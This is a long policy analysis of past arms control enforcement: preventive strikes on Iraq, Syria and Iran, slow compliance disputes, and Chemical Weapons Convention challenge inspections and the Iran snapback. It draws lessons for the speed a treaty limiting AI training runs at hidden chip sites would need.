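Nearly all the information about mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Some officials had serious doubts about him before the war, but nobody passed these on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech to the United Nations. The president's daily briefings made matters worse by carrying a stream of short reports that seemed to confirm one another even when they came from the same source.

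The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) replied that the inquiry had not settled whether the White House had pushed too hard, so nobody could tell whether the recommended reforms addressed the real cause. Under an AI treaty, better analytical methods would help little if a government had already decided to attack.

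The United States and its allies could have allowed a few more months of inspections at little risk, because even under the mistaken estimate Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 to 2009. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops.

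### Syria's reactor, 2007

In March 2007 Israeli agents obtained detailed photographs from the home of a senior Syrian nuclear official, according to JNS's *New Details of 2007 Syria Operation May Provide Insight into Iran Attack*. The photographs showed that a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. In April the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, took the evidence to the White House, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*.

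Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, had a team examine the case for months. He then told President George W. Bush how confident he was in each part of it, according to an account quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2011).

| Claim | Hayden's confidence |
|---|---|
| The building is a reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea have been cooperating on nuclear work for ten years | High |
| North Korea built the reactor | Medium |
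| The reactor is part of a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

Analysts had low confidence in the last judgement because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, or any means of making fuel for the reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Unlike in 2002, the president received four claims, each with its own level of confidence, instead of a single conclusion.

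Bush refused to strike. He wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his own intelligence agencies said the building was part of a weapons programme, and he told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he would use diplomatic pressure instead. Israel had the same evidence but more to fear from a Syrian bomb, so it needed less certainty before attacking. Its aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September, about six months after the agents found the photographs.

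The two governments also disagreed about how Syria would respond. Hayden's analysts expected President Bashar al-Assad to start an all-out war if the United States attacked. Mossad's chief thought Assad would hold back, and Hayden later admitted that the Israelis had been right, Ynetnews reports. Israel made restraint easier by staying silent about the strike, which let Syria protest quietly about its airspace and deny that there had been a reactor. By contrast, Israel had boasted of the Osirak raid in 1981 before the pilots were home, according to the Jewish Policy Center. American officials kept their evidence secret until April 2008 because they thought publishing it would put Syria under great pressure to retaliate, The Washington Times (2008) reported.

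The IAEA was slow to confirm the main claim. Inspectors visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In 2025, after Assad's fall, it reported further uranium particles at one of three sites that might have been connected to the reactor.

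A treaty enforcer would not necessarily have needed the judgement that worried Bush. Syria had a duty to tell the IAEA about any reactor it was building, so the claim Hayden made with high confidence was enough to establish a violation. A rule against undeclared chips would work in the same way. But proof of a violation does not show that it is dangerous enough to justify bombing.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

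The attackers had better information about Iran's nuclear material than in any earlier case, because inspectors had measured it. At the time of the first strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% used in weapons. This stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities. The evidence that Iran was building a bomb was much weaker. In March 2025 American intelligence still judged that it was not, and the IAEA said it had no proof of a systematic effort. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a weapon within months or perhaps a year.

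Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, after two months of US-Iranian talks and the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Inspectors were due that day at a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had just declared. They had to cancel, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

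American bombers joined Israel's attack on Iran on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). American officials estimated that the strikes had set the programme back about two years, but a leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. Iran fired more than 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. After giving notice, it also fired at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed the next day. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

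The uranium may well have survived, since Iran could move it in containers, but Iran has not said what became of it. The IAEA cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months. Since the first strikes, they had visited only the power plant at Bushehr.

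The second round began on 28 February 2026, about three weeks into new talks. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The stated aims went well beyond the nuclear programme to include a change of government, so this round is a less direct test of enforcement. Iran also retaliated on a far larger scale. It attacked American allies around the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel shortage. During renewed strikes in June it fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to Associated Press' *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). The fighting has killed at least 9,000 people across the region. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that an American naval blockade was still in place in early December and that President Trump said he no longer needed an agreement.

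Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States threatened to attack its nuclear sites. It also wanted assurances that information about its programme would stay confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A state that expects more bombing has an obvious motive to hide where its remaining material is, though Iran also has other reasons to keep inspectors out, and Western governments accuse it of stonewalling.

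An attack on a data centre could have the same two effects. The buildings and chips are easy to hit, but the violator can move a finished model even more easily than uranium. If inspectors' reports seem to have been used to choose targets, other states, including those that have complied, may stop admitting inspectors.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Confidence before the attack | Time spent waiting | Was it right? | What followed |
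|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | High that Iraq wanted a bomb | Several years | Partly; the reactor was poorly suited | No retaliation; a secret programme |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | High, but largely from one soil sample | 13 days after the embassy bombings | Probably not | Protests and calls for an inspection |
| Iraq, 2003 | Moderate on nuclear weapons | Five months after the main estimate | No | Invasion and a long war |
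| Syria, 2007 | High on the reactor, low on weapons | Six months | Very likely, on the reactor | No retaliation; Syria did not rebuild |
| Iran, June 2025 | High on the uranium, disputed on weapons | Two months of talks | Yes on the uranium | Twelve days of war; inspectors shut out |
| Iran, February 2026 | Stockpile no longer verified | Three weeks of talks | Unknown | A regional war, still unresolved in December |

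Waiting longer did not reliably prevent mistakes. The United States had months in 2002 and 2003 to assess Iraq's weapons programmes and still misjudged them, because its analysts discounted what the inspectors found. An AI treaty could require faster decisions than any of these cases did, since even the 13 days before the al-Shifa strike are more than four times as long as the run at the 10,000-chip site.

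The air strikes generally hit their targets, but that doesn't show how much they delayed the programmes. Only Syria's programme seems to have stopped, and Syria may have had no way to replace a reactor that depended on North Korean help. Four years later it was in a civil war. Reiter, quoted in Duck of Minerva, concludes more broadly that preventive attacks on weapons programmes "generally fail". This is a good reason not to expect one strike to end a programme, but it may be too harsh a judgement of strikes meant only to cause a few months' delay. Such a delay could matter a great deal if a violator were about to finish training a dangerous system.

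Restraint after a strike seems to have depended on the target's means and on whether its leaders could hold back without humiliation. Sudan lacked the means to retaliate. Syria had missiles but could pretend that nothing important had happened. Iran had missiles and had been attacked publicly, but in June 2025 it gave warning before striking the base in Qatar and then accepted a ceasefire. Eight months later the attackers killed Iran's leader, which left it much less reason to keep its retaliation symbolic.

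Israel's approach in Syria would be hard to copy under a treaty. The treaty's parties would probably want to publish their evidence, both to justify using force and to deter others, but in Syria's case American officials thought publication might push Assad into retaliating. Covert sabotage would let the accused state save face, though it would leave everyone else unsure whether a violation had occurred.

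These cases are also a biased sample, because governments tend to attack countries they expect to be unable to hit back hard. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, but that states have seriously considered them on several other occasions. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but attacked neither, partly for fear of a wider war.

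None of the countries attacked could retaliate as a nuclear great power could. In the earlier example, a 3% risk of catastrophic war put the threshold for a strike at 60%. A government considering whether to bomb a single building in Syria might reasonably have put the risk at 0.1%, which would lower the threshold to 2%. These attacks give no reason to think that the risk would be below 3% if the target were a data centre in China or the United States.

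## How long arms control disputes took to resolve

Governments rarely attack a suspected violator. Far more often they ask for an explanation, reject it and go on arguing, sometimes for years. The table gives the main dates in five nuclear disputes. A "finding" here is a formal conclusion by the accusing government or the IAEA's 35-state board that a violation occurred.

| Dispute | First sign | Formal accusation | Finding | Outcome |
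|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | July 1983 | January 1984 ("almost certainly" a violation) | February 1985 | Admission, October 1989 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2013 or earlier | 2013, in private | July 2014 | End of the treaty, August 2019 |
| North Korea's plutonium | Mid-1992 | February 1993 | April 1993 | Agreed Framework, October 1994 |
| Iran's enrichment programme | August 2002 | June 2003 | September 2005 | Report to the Security Council, February 2006 |
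| Iran's undeclared sites | 2019 | June 2020 | June 2025 | Vote to report to the Security Council, September 2026 |

Only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended with the violator agreeing to undo the violation. In the two Iranian cases, the "outcome" was only the point when another body took over the dispute.

### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Large radars take longer to build than anything else in such a defence, so restricting them gave each side plenty of warning if the other began to cheat. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country's territory and face outward.

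In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. It had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, so detection had already taken years. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a leaked secret report to describe the dispute that followed. General Richard Ellis, the American delegate to the ABM treaty's commission, asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had settled the matter. His Soviet counterpart refused and said the radar would track spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. American analysts replied that it could not follow the launches or landings of Soviet spacecraft, and that it closed the last gap in Soviet early warning.

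At least one Soviet official privately agreed with the Americans that the radar contradicted the treaty. Vitaly Katayev wrote this in an internal note in December 1986, which George Washington University has published. His government took almost three more years to say so. In the meantime, according to Bunn (1990) in *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, it offered to stop construction if the United States gave up radars in Greenland and Britain, or to dismantle the equipment if Washington accepted a strict reading of the treaty. Members of the US Congress inspected the site in September 1987, and Mikhail Gorbachev halted construction a month later, four years after Ellis had asked for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to 1988. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later its foreign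 minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called it a violation.

### A missile that Russia denied having

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A banned Russian missile, the 9M729, dates back to the mid-2000s, according to an article putting the American case in The Moscow Times (2019). It is unclear when the United States first suspected a violation, but it raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and formally accused it in July 2014. Russia responded the same month by accusing the United States of breaking the treaty with an American launcher, according to a timeline by NTI (2019), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

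The Moscow Times (2018) reported that, according to American officials, Russia first denied that the missile existed and later said that it complied with the treaty. By the White House's count, nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings achieved nothing. Meanwhile, Russia equipped several battalions with the missile. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty six months later. As a penalty, withdrawal mainly freed Russia from a limit it was already breaking.

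### North Korea's missing plutonium

The North Korean dispute was the fastest of the five. North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA on 4 May 1992, and inspections began that month. Inspectors analysed samples of plutonium and of the waste left over from producing it, and the two did not match. The IAEA took this as a sign that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two structures of a kind normally used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had disguised them with trees and other camouflage, according to an IAEA history on a United Nations website, and it refused to let inspectors in because the buildings were military. The agency's head, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, and the board backed him on 25 February 1993. Fifteen days later, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty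 (NPT). On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, reported at the time that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium programme but put off the disputed inspections for years. The freeze was valuable, but it did not settle how much plutonium North Korea had already made. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

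### Iran and the IAEA board

Press reports revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The head of the IAEA asked about it in September and arranged to visit in October, but the visit did not happen until the following February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records many smaller delays. Inspectors sent Iran written questions on 26 February 2003 and received the answers on 4 June, 98 days later. Iran at first kept them out of a workshop in Tehran that had made centrifuge parts, then let them into some of the building in March and all of it in May. By June the agency had established that Iran had failed to declare 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds imported in 1991.

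A fuller report in November 2003 described many more breaches, but the IAEA's board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. The resolution containing that finding, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2005), bases it on the breaches in the 2003 report, so the board had enough evidence 22 months before it made the finding. It then waited until February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council.

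Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections until 2005, thinks this delay was a mistake. In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, he says that by the time the council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, ten months after the board's report, it was too late to make Iran obey. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, defends the board in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment voluntarily in October 2003, and nearly all the board's members were content to support that deal by holding back.

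Jenkins has a point, because waiting is much safer when the suspected activity has stopped. But Iran's suspension was narrower than the board had requested, and Iran could end it at any time. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005, and the board made its finding within weeks.

The later dispute, over traces of uranium at undeclared sites and a programme that the agency believed had ended in the early 2000s, took even longer. Iran had failed to explain the traces since 2019, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution that found it in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The board did not vote to report Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, when the measure passed 23 to 3 with Russia and China opposed. The council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*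 (2026).

### Where the time went

| Dispute | First sign to finding | Finding to outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 1 year 7 months | 4 years 8 months | 6 years 3 months |
| 9M729 | About 1 year | 5 years 1 month | About 6 years |
| North Korea | About 9 months | 1 year 6 months | About 2 years 3 months |
| Iran's enrichment | Just over 3 years | 4 months | About 3½ years |
| Iran's undeclared sites | About 6 years | 1 year 3 months | About 7 years |

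In the first three disputes, most of the time passed after the accusers had concluded that there was a violation. Iran's enrichment appears to be an exception only because the board delayed its finding. If the evidence was complete in November 2003, the agency spent 15 months gathering it and the board took another 27 months to decide to report it. Better satellites or more inspectors would have shortened these disputes by less than half.

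Ambiguous evidence still caused some of the delay. The Soviet Union said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, a weak explanation but not an absurd one, because a radar that detects missiles can also do that. The Reagan administration took more than a year to move from calling the radar "almost certainly" a violation to calling it a definite one. Computer chips present the same difficulty. A government caught with a hidden cluster might say that it was running existing models for its hospitals, and inspectors would have to examine the machines to check. The MIRI draft would ban undeclared clusters, so inspectors could leave that question until later.

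Secrecy slowed the missile dispute more than the others. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) notes that the American finding of 2014 gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence, probably to protect intelligence sources. The United States did not publish the missile's Russian name until late 2017 and gave further details only in late 2018, according to a later edition of the report. American officials said they had privately given Moscow the dates and coordinates of the tests, but outsiders had little to judge by for more than three years, and Russia could easily deny the accusation. In the North Korean case, by contrast, the Americans showed their images to the agency, and the board soon supported an inspection.

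Much of the rest of the argument was about what the treaties meant. Iran said that only a stricter agreement, which was not yet in force, would require it to admit inspectors to the workshop. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report non-compliance but doesn't define the term or set a deadline, and some diplomats took this to mean that the board could wait as long as it liked, according to New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*. Jenkins thinks a precise definition would be dangerous, because a majority of the board might use it to excuse a serious violation that fell just outside it. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to deadlines. Later agreements have included them, for example for inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites and for the "snapback" of sanctions on Iran.

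Accusers also had to get their allies' support. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty, European governments feared a new arms race. Germany and others persuaded him to give Russia another 60 days to comply, and in return NATO's foreign ministers formally declared Russia in "material breach", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). The delay won the United States unanimous support, though Russia did not change its behaviour.

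Some governments and officials preferred not to reach a conclusion because they would then have had to act on it. Goldschmidt says the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance" in November 2003 and wrote instead that Iran was "in breach of its obligation to comply", leaving the formal finding to the board. Conservative critics made a similar complaint about Washington in 1983, when Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating* accused the Reagan administration of refusing to acknowledge the evidence of Soviet violations. The administration soon became very willing to accuse the Soviet Union but found it much harder to choose a response, the problem Iklé had described in 1961. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished five years after the satellite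 spotted the radar.

An accused state can also demand a concession in return for ending its violation. From October 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of space-based lasers and other exotic defences, a reading that most of the treaty's American negotiators rejected. In response, the Soviet Union offered for more than a year to dismantle the radar only if the United States dropped the claim. An accuser whose own compliance is in doubt should expect similar demands. Under an AI treaty, for instance, a state accused of hiding chips might point to an unexplained gap in its accuser's chip records.

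### Disputes that ended quietly

These five cases became famous partly because they went badly, and many others never made the news. The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed disputes like these in private. It met every spring and autumn, and at other times if both sides agreed, but it could not rule that either side had broken the treaty. According to Bunn, the US government reported in 1982 that in every case it had raised there, either the Soviet activity had stopped or new information had eased US concern.

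The Soviet Union once seemed to be digging new missile silos, which another agreement prohibited. Its delegates said these were command centres, and workers eventually laid out the pieces for American satellites to see. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed an air-defence radar operating during missile-defence tests. The Soviet Union stopped this practice soon after the Americans raised it, but the two sides did not agree on exactly what the rule prohibited until 1978.

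A dispute over radar parts was resolved almost as smoothly, even though relations were worse by then. In 1987 pieces of a dismantled radar turned up near a factory in Gomel, and the United States said the Soviet Union was illegally deploying it. The Soviet Union invited American inspectors that December, though the treaty did not require it to. When the Americans were still not satisfied, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy the parts, and did so the following winter.

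The IAEA has had quick successes too, mostly with states that had decided to cooperate. Libya gave up its secret weapons programme, and about two months after the agency's February 2004 report, the Security Council issued a statement welcoming the decision. South Korea also cooperated after it admitted to undeclared experiments in 2004, and the agency's board never found it in non-compliance. But inspectors took until 2007 to conclude that it had no other undeclared material or activities.

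In the quick cases, the accused lost little by giving way. Switching off a radar during tests or scrapping some old parts meant little to the Soviet military. The Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, was a building the size of "the Egyptian Pyramids", in Shevardnadze's words, and part of a national warning network. A secret AI project that a government considers vital to its security would probably be more like Krasnoyarsk than like the parts at Gomel. But routine talks could still resolve many false alarms, such as a suspicious power load that turns out to be a paper mill, and leave more time for the serious cases.

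### Compared with the two chip sites

The 10,000-chip site would reach the MIRI draft's training limit in 2.9 days, and the 1,000-chip site would reach it in 29 days. The table shows how many such runs each site could complete, one after another, during some of the delays in these disputes.

| Delay | Days | Runs at the 10,000-chip site | Runs at the 1,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's last chance for Russia, 2018–19 | 60 | 21 | 2 |
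| Libya, agency report to Security Council statement | About 60 | 21 | 2 |
| Iran's answers to written questions, 2003 | 98 | 34 | 3 |
| Natanz, first inquiry to first visit | About 150 | 52 | 5 |
| North Korea, declaration to finding | 332 | 115 | 11 |
| Krasnoyarsk, first sighting to admission | About 2,280 | 790 | 79 |

All of these delays are too long, even for the smaller site. The MIRI draft allows five days to answer an inquiry, which would be about 20 times as fast as Iran's reply in 2003 but still too slow for the larger site.

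Diplomats could have a little more time than this comparison suggests, because a dispute could begin while the violator was still installing its chips. North Korea's declaration led to a demand for a special inspection in under ten months, and an AI project that needed a year of construction might leave enough time for a similar demand. But the construction might not be detected early, since the Krasnoyarsk radar had been under construction for years when a satellite found it, and a hidden chip site is far smaller.

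### Low stakes and slow programmes

Perhaps these disputes took years because the parties could tolerate the delay. If so, they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to an AI project that frightened them.

Krasnoyarsk fits this explanation well. The radar buildings were still empty shells when the dispute ended. They had ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear blast, and the radar's frequency was badly suited to guiding interceptors. The CIA reportedly concluded that it was "not well designed" for missile defence, and Harold Brown, the former defence secretary, said in 1985 that he did not consider it a great threat. Patience also helped get the radar dismantled. Bunn argues that the Soviet Union would have had no reason to dismantle it if the United States had abandoned the treaty over the radar, as many officials recommended.

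The pace also looks less slow when measured against the deadline. In 1983 American analysts expected the radar to start working in 1987 or 1988, so the six months between the first sighting and the public accusation took about 11% of the time available. The same share of a chip site's run would be just under eight hours at the larger site and about three days at the smaller one. If diplomats sped up in proportion, they might make a first accusation in time, but for the larger site a government would have to gather its evidence and agree on a position in a single working day.

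The other cases fit less well. A North Korean bomb was a much greater danger than a badly placed radar, yet the IAEA was only modestly faster, reaching a finding in 11 months, compared with 19 for the radar. To finish before the larger site's run did, the IAEA's board would have had to be more than 100 times as fast. With Iran, the stakes were also high, and the board knew that time mattered. In June 2004 it endorsed ElBaradei's statement that it was essential to close the remaining issues "within the next few months", but it did not report Iran to the Security Council until 20 months later.

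Governments would also have to agree that the stakes were high. The MIRI draft's limit is deliberately low, so officials who doubted the danger of superintelligence could easily treat a breach as a technicality, like a radar facing the wrong way. Those who took the danger seriously might well sit on the same council, and they would want to act within days.

Fear makes governments act quickly, but mostly outside the treaty's procedures. The United States bombed al-Shifa 13 days after the attacks on its embassies, and Israel struck Iran one day after the IAEA's board reached a finding that had taken it six years. If an AI treaty offers only a slow procedure, a frightened government is likely to ignore it and use force. A faster procedure would have to shorten the stage that took longest in most of these disputes, which was deciding what to do once governments had the evidence.

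## Voting rules and automatic triggers

A treaty's drafters can speed up its council's decisions by choosing what happens when members cannot agree. An approval rule blocks a response until enough members vote for it. A default-action rule lets the response go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. An automatic rule starts the response when a defined event occurs, without a vote.

| Rule | If the council does nothing | Who gains by stalling | Example |
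|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No response | The accused | New UN sanctions |
| Default action | The response goes ahead | The accuser | Chemical weapons inspections |
| Automatic | The response goes ahead | Nobody, once the event has happened | The lifting of UN sanctions on Iran |

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council's resolution on the deal ended the sanctions as soon as the Council received an IAEA report that Iran had taken the agreed steps (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

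An approval rule can require a simple majority, a larger majority or, like the MIRI draft's consensus rule, no objections. None of these rules limits how long a decision may take. Suppose a council meets once a day and each meeting has a 20% chance of producing enough votes. The council would take five days on average to act, with an 11% chance of taking more than ten. It would have about an even chance of acting within the 2.9 days that the run at the 10,000-chip site takes. A default-action rule replaces this uncertain wait with a fixed one.

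### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers two ways to pursue a suspicion. The milder one is to ask for an explanation. Under *Article IX*, the Executive Council of the organisation that runs the treaty passes the request to the accused state within 24 hours, and that state has ten days to answer. If doubts remain after 60 days, the accuser can ask for a special session of all the parties. According to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, some states have recently asked for explanations about Sudan, where the authorities have allegedly built up a secret stock of chlorine weapons.

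The stronger option is a challenge inspection. Any party can demand one at any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

The council has 41 members, so 31 must vote to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, only the other 39 members can vote, and nine abstentions are enough to let the inspection go ahead. If the convention had instead required three quarters of the members to approve an inspection, nine abstentions would have blocked it. Many governments would rather not take sides, so the default matters a great deal.

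*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the timetable. The table assumes that inspectors arrive after the minimum 12 hours' notice and that every later step takes as long as the annex allows. The table also shows when the two hidden chip sites would reach the MIRI draft's limit if their runs began when the accused state received notice.

| Event | Hours after notice |
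|---|---|
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 12 |
| The accused state starts recording vehicles leaving the site | 24 |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 48 |
| *The 10,000-chip site finishes its run* | *69* |
| Inspectors get inside | 120 |
| The inspection ends | 204 |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 276, plus the journey home |
| *The 1,000-chip site finishes its run* | *694* |

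Inspectors would enter the site five days after notice, about 30 times as fast as the IAEA's first visit to Natanz. That is too slow for the larger site but leaves ample time at the smaller one, if someone detects the run early. At most kinds of declared site, inspectors must get in within 39 hours of notice. This shorter limit is another reason for an AI treaty to encourage states to declare their data centres.

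The annex also limits what an accused state can gain by arguing. The state may propose a different boundary for the inspection, but it has to include everything the accuser asked to see. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the accused state's boundary applies and the inspection goes ahead.

An AI treaty could not copy these rules unchanged. They let inspectors search cargo vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their cars, but a violator could carry out a finished model on a small drive or send it through a cable. The rules also let the accused state log off its computers to protect secrets, which would hide much of what an AI inspector needs to see.

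Inspectors would also need transport to the site. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop in which 28 experts worked through an imaginary case that called for 30 inspectors. No charter aircraft were available, and the two airlines that flew there daily could each take only ten passengers per flight, so the full team would have needed two days of flights. An AI inspectorate would do better to station people and equipment near the main computing regions.

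### Why no state has asked for one

Tucker found that no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first five years. No state is known to have requested one since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither asked for an inspection.

Tucker's explanations all concern the accuser. A government has to consider the political effects, may have to reveal intelligence sources, and may fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. Inspectors would be unlikely to find conclusive proof, such as filled shells, though they might find a suspicious pattern of discrepancies. If a government accused a rival publicly and inspectors found nothing, the next accusation would probably be harder to believe.

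There may have been no requests because the threat of an inspection is enough to deter cheating, but the unresolved American accusations count against this. Some officials were already worried in 2002 that the threat would lose credibility if nobody ever requested an inspection.

A default-action rule therefore removes the need for a vote, but some government still has to make the accusation. An AI treaty could let the inspectorate start an inspection itself, or let certain evidence trigger one automatically. Regular practice inspections would also make a real one less insulting. At least eight countries, including the United States, India and Pakistan, had held trial challenge inspections by 2002.

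### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 resolution on Iran also contained a default-action rule, known as the snapback. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so the drafters required a vote to keep the old sanctions lifted instead of a vote to impose new ones. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and if no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt it, six earlier resolutions, including their sanctions, would come back into force. The United States, Britain and France could each veto the resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning by themselves.

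France, Germany and Britain (the E3) gave notice on 28 August 2025. Their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) accused Iran of exceeding the deal's limits since 2019 and said the IAEA could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal for six months to allow more talks, but lost by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The sanctions returned the next evening, 30 days after the notice.

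The Council took from 2006 to 2010 to pass those six resolutions. The snapback restored them in a month, and without it Russia and China would almost certainly have blocked them. But the E3 had begun the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, so the 30 days followed more than five and a half years of talks. They gave notice only when the snapback was close to its expiry date of 18 October 2025. Even 30 days would be too long for AI, because the larger chip site could complete ten runs in that time and the smaller site could complete one.

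### A disputed trigger and missing monitors

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025), they argue that the E3 had no right to use the snapback because the E3 had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not completed the dispute procedure. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification by a participant.

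The text favours Britain, since it only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure, but it leaves open whether a state that has broken its own commitments can still give notice. That question had already arisen in 2020, when, as Iran's Mission to the UN points out, the United States tried to use the snapback after leaving the deal and the Council did not accept its right to do so. A default-action rule prevents opponents from voting a response down, but they can still argue that nobody triggered the rule properly.

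UN officials treated the sanctions as restored and put the sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. They did not need a vote to do this. Most of the steps that did need agreement never happened. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a sanctions committee with no chair, in which Russia and China opposed updates to the list and rejected candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. Appointing the panel required consensus, so the Council went a year without one. The two countries then vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026).

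The American analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate this panel. By that standard, the snapback failed. Most Council members think states still have a legal duty to apply the sanctions, but no independent experts report on who is evading them.

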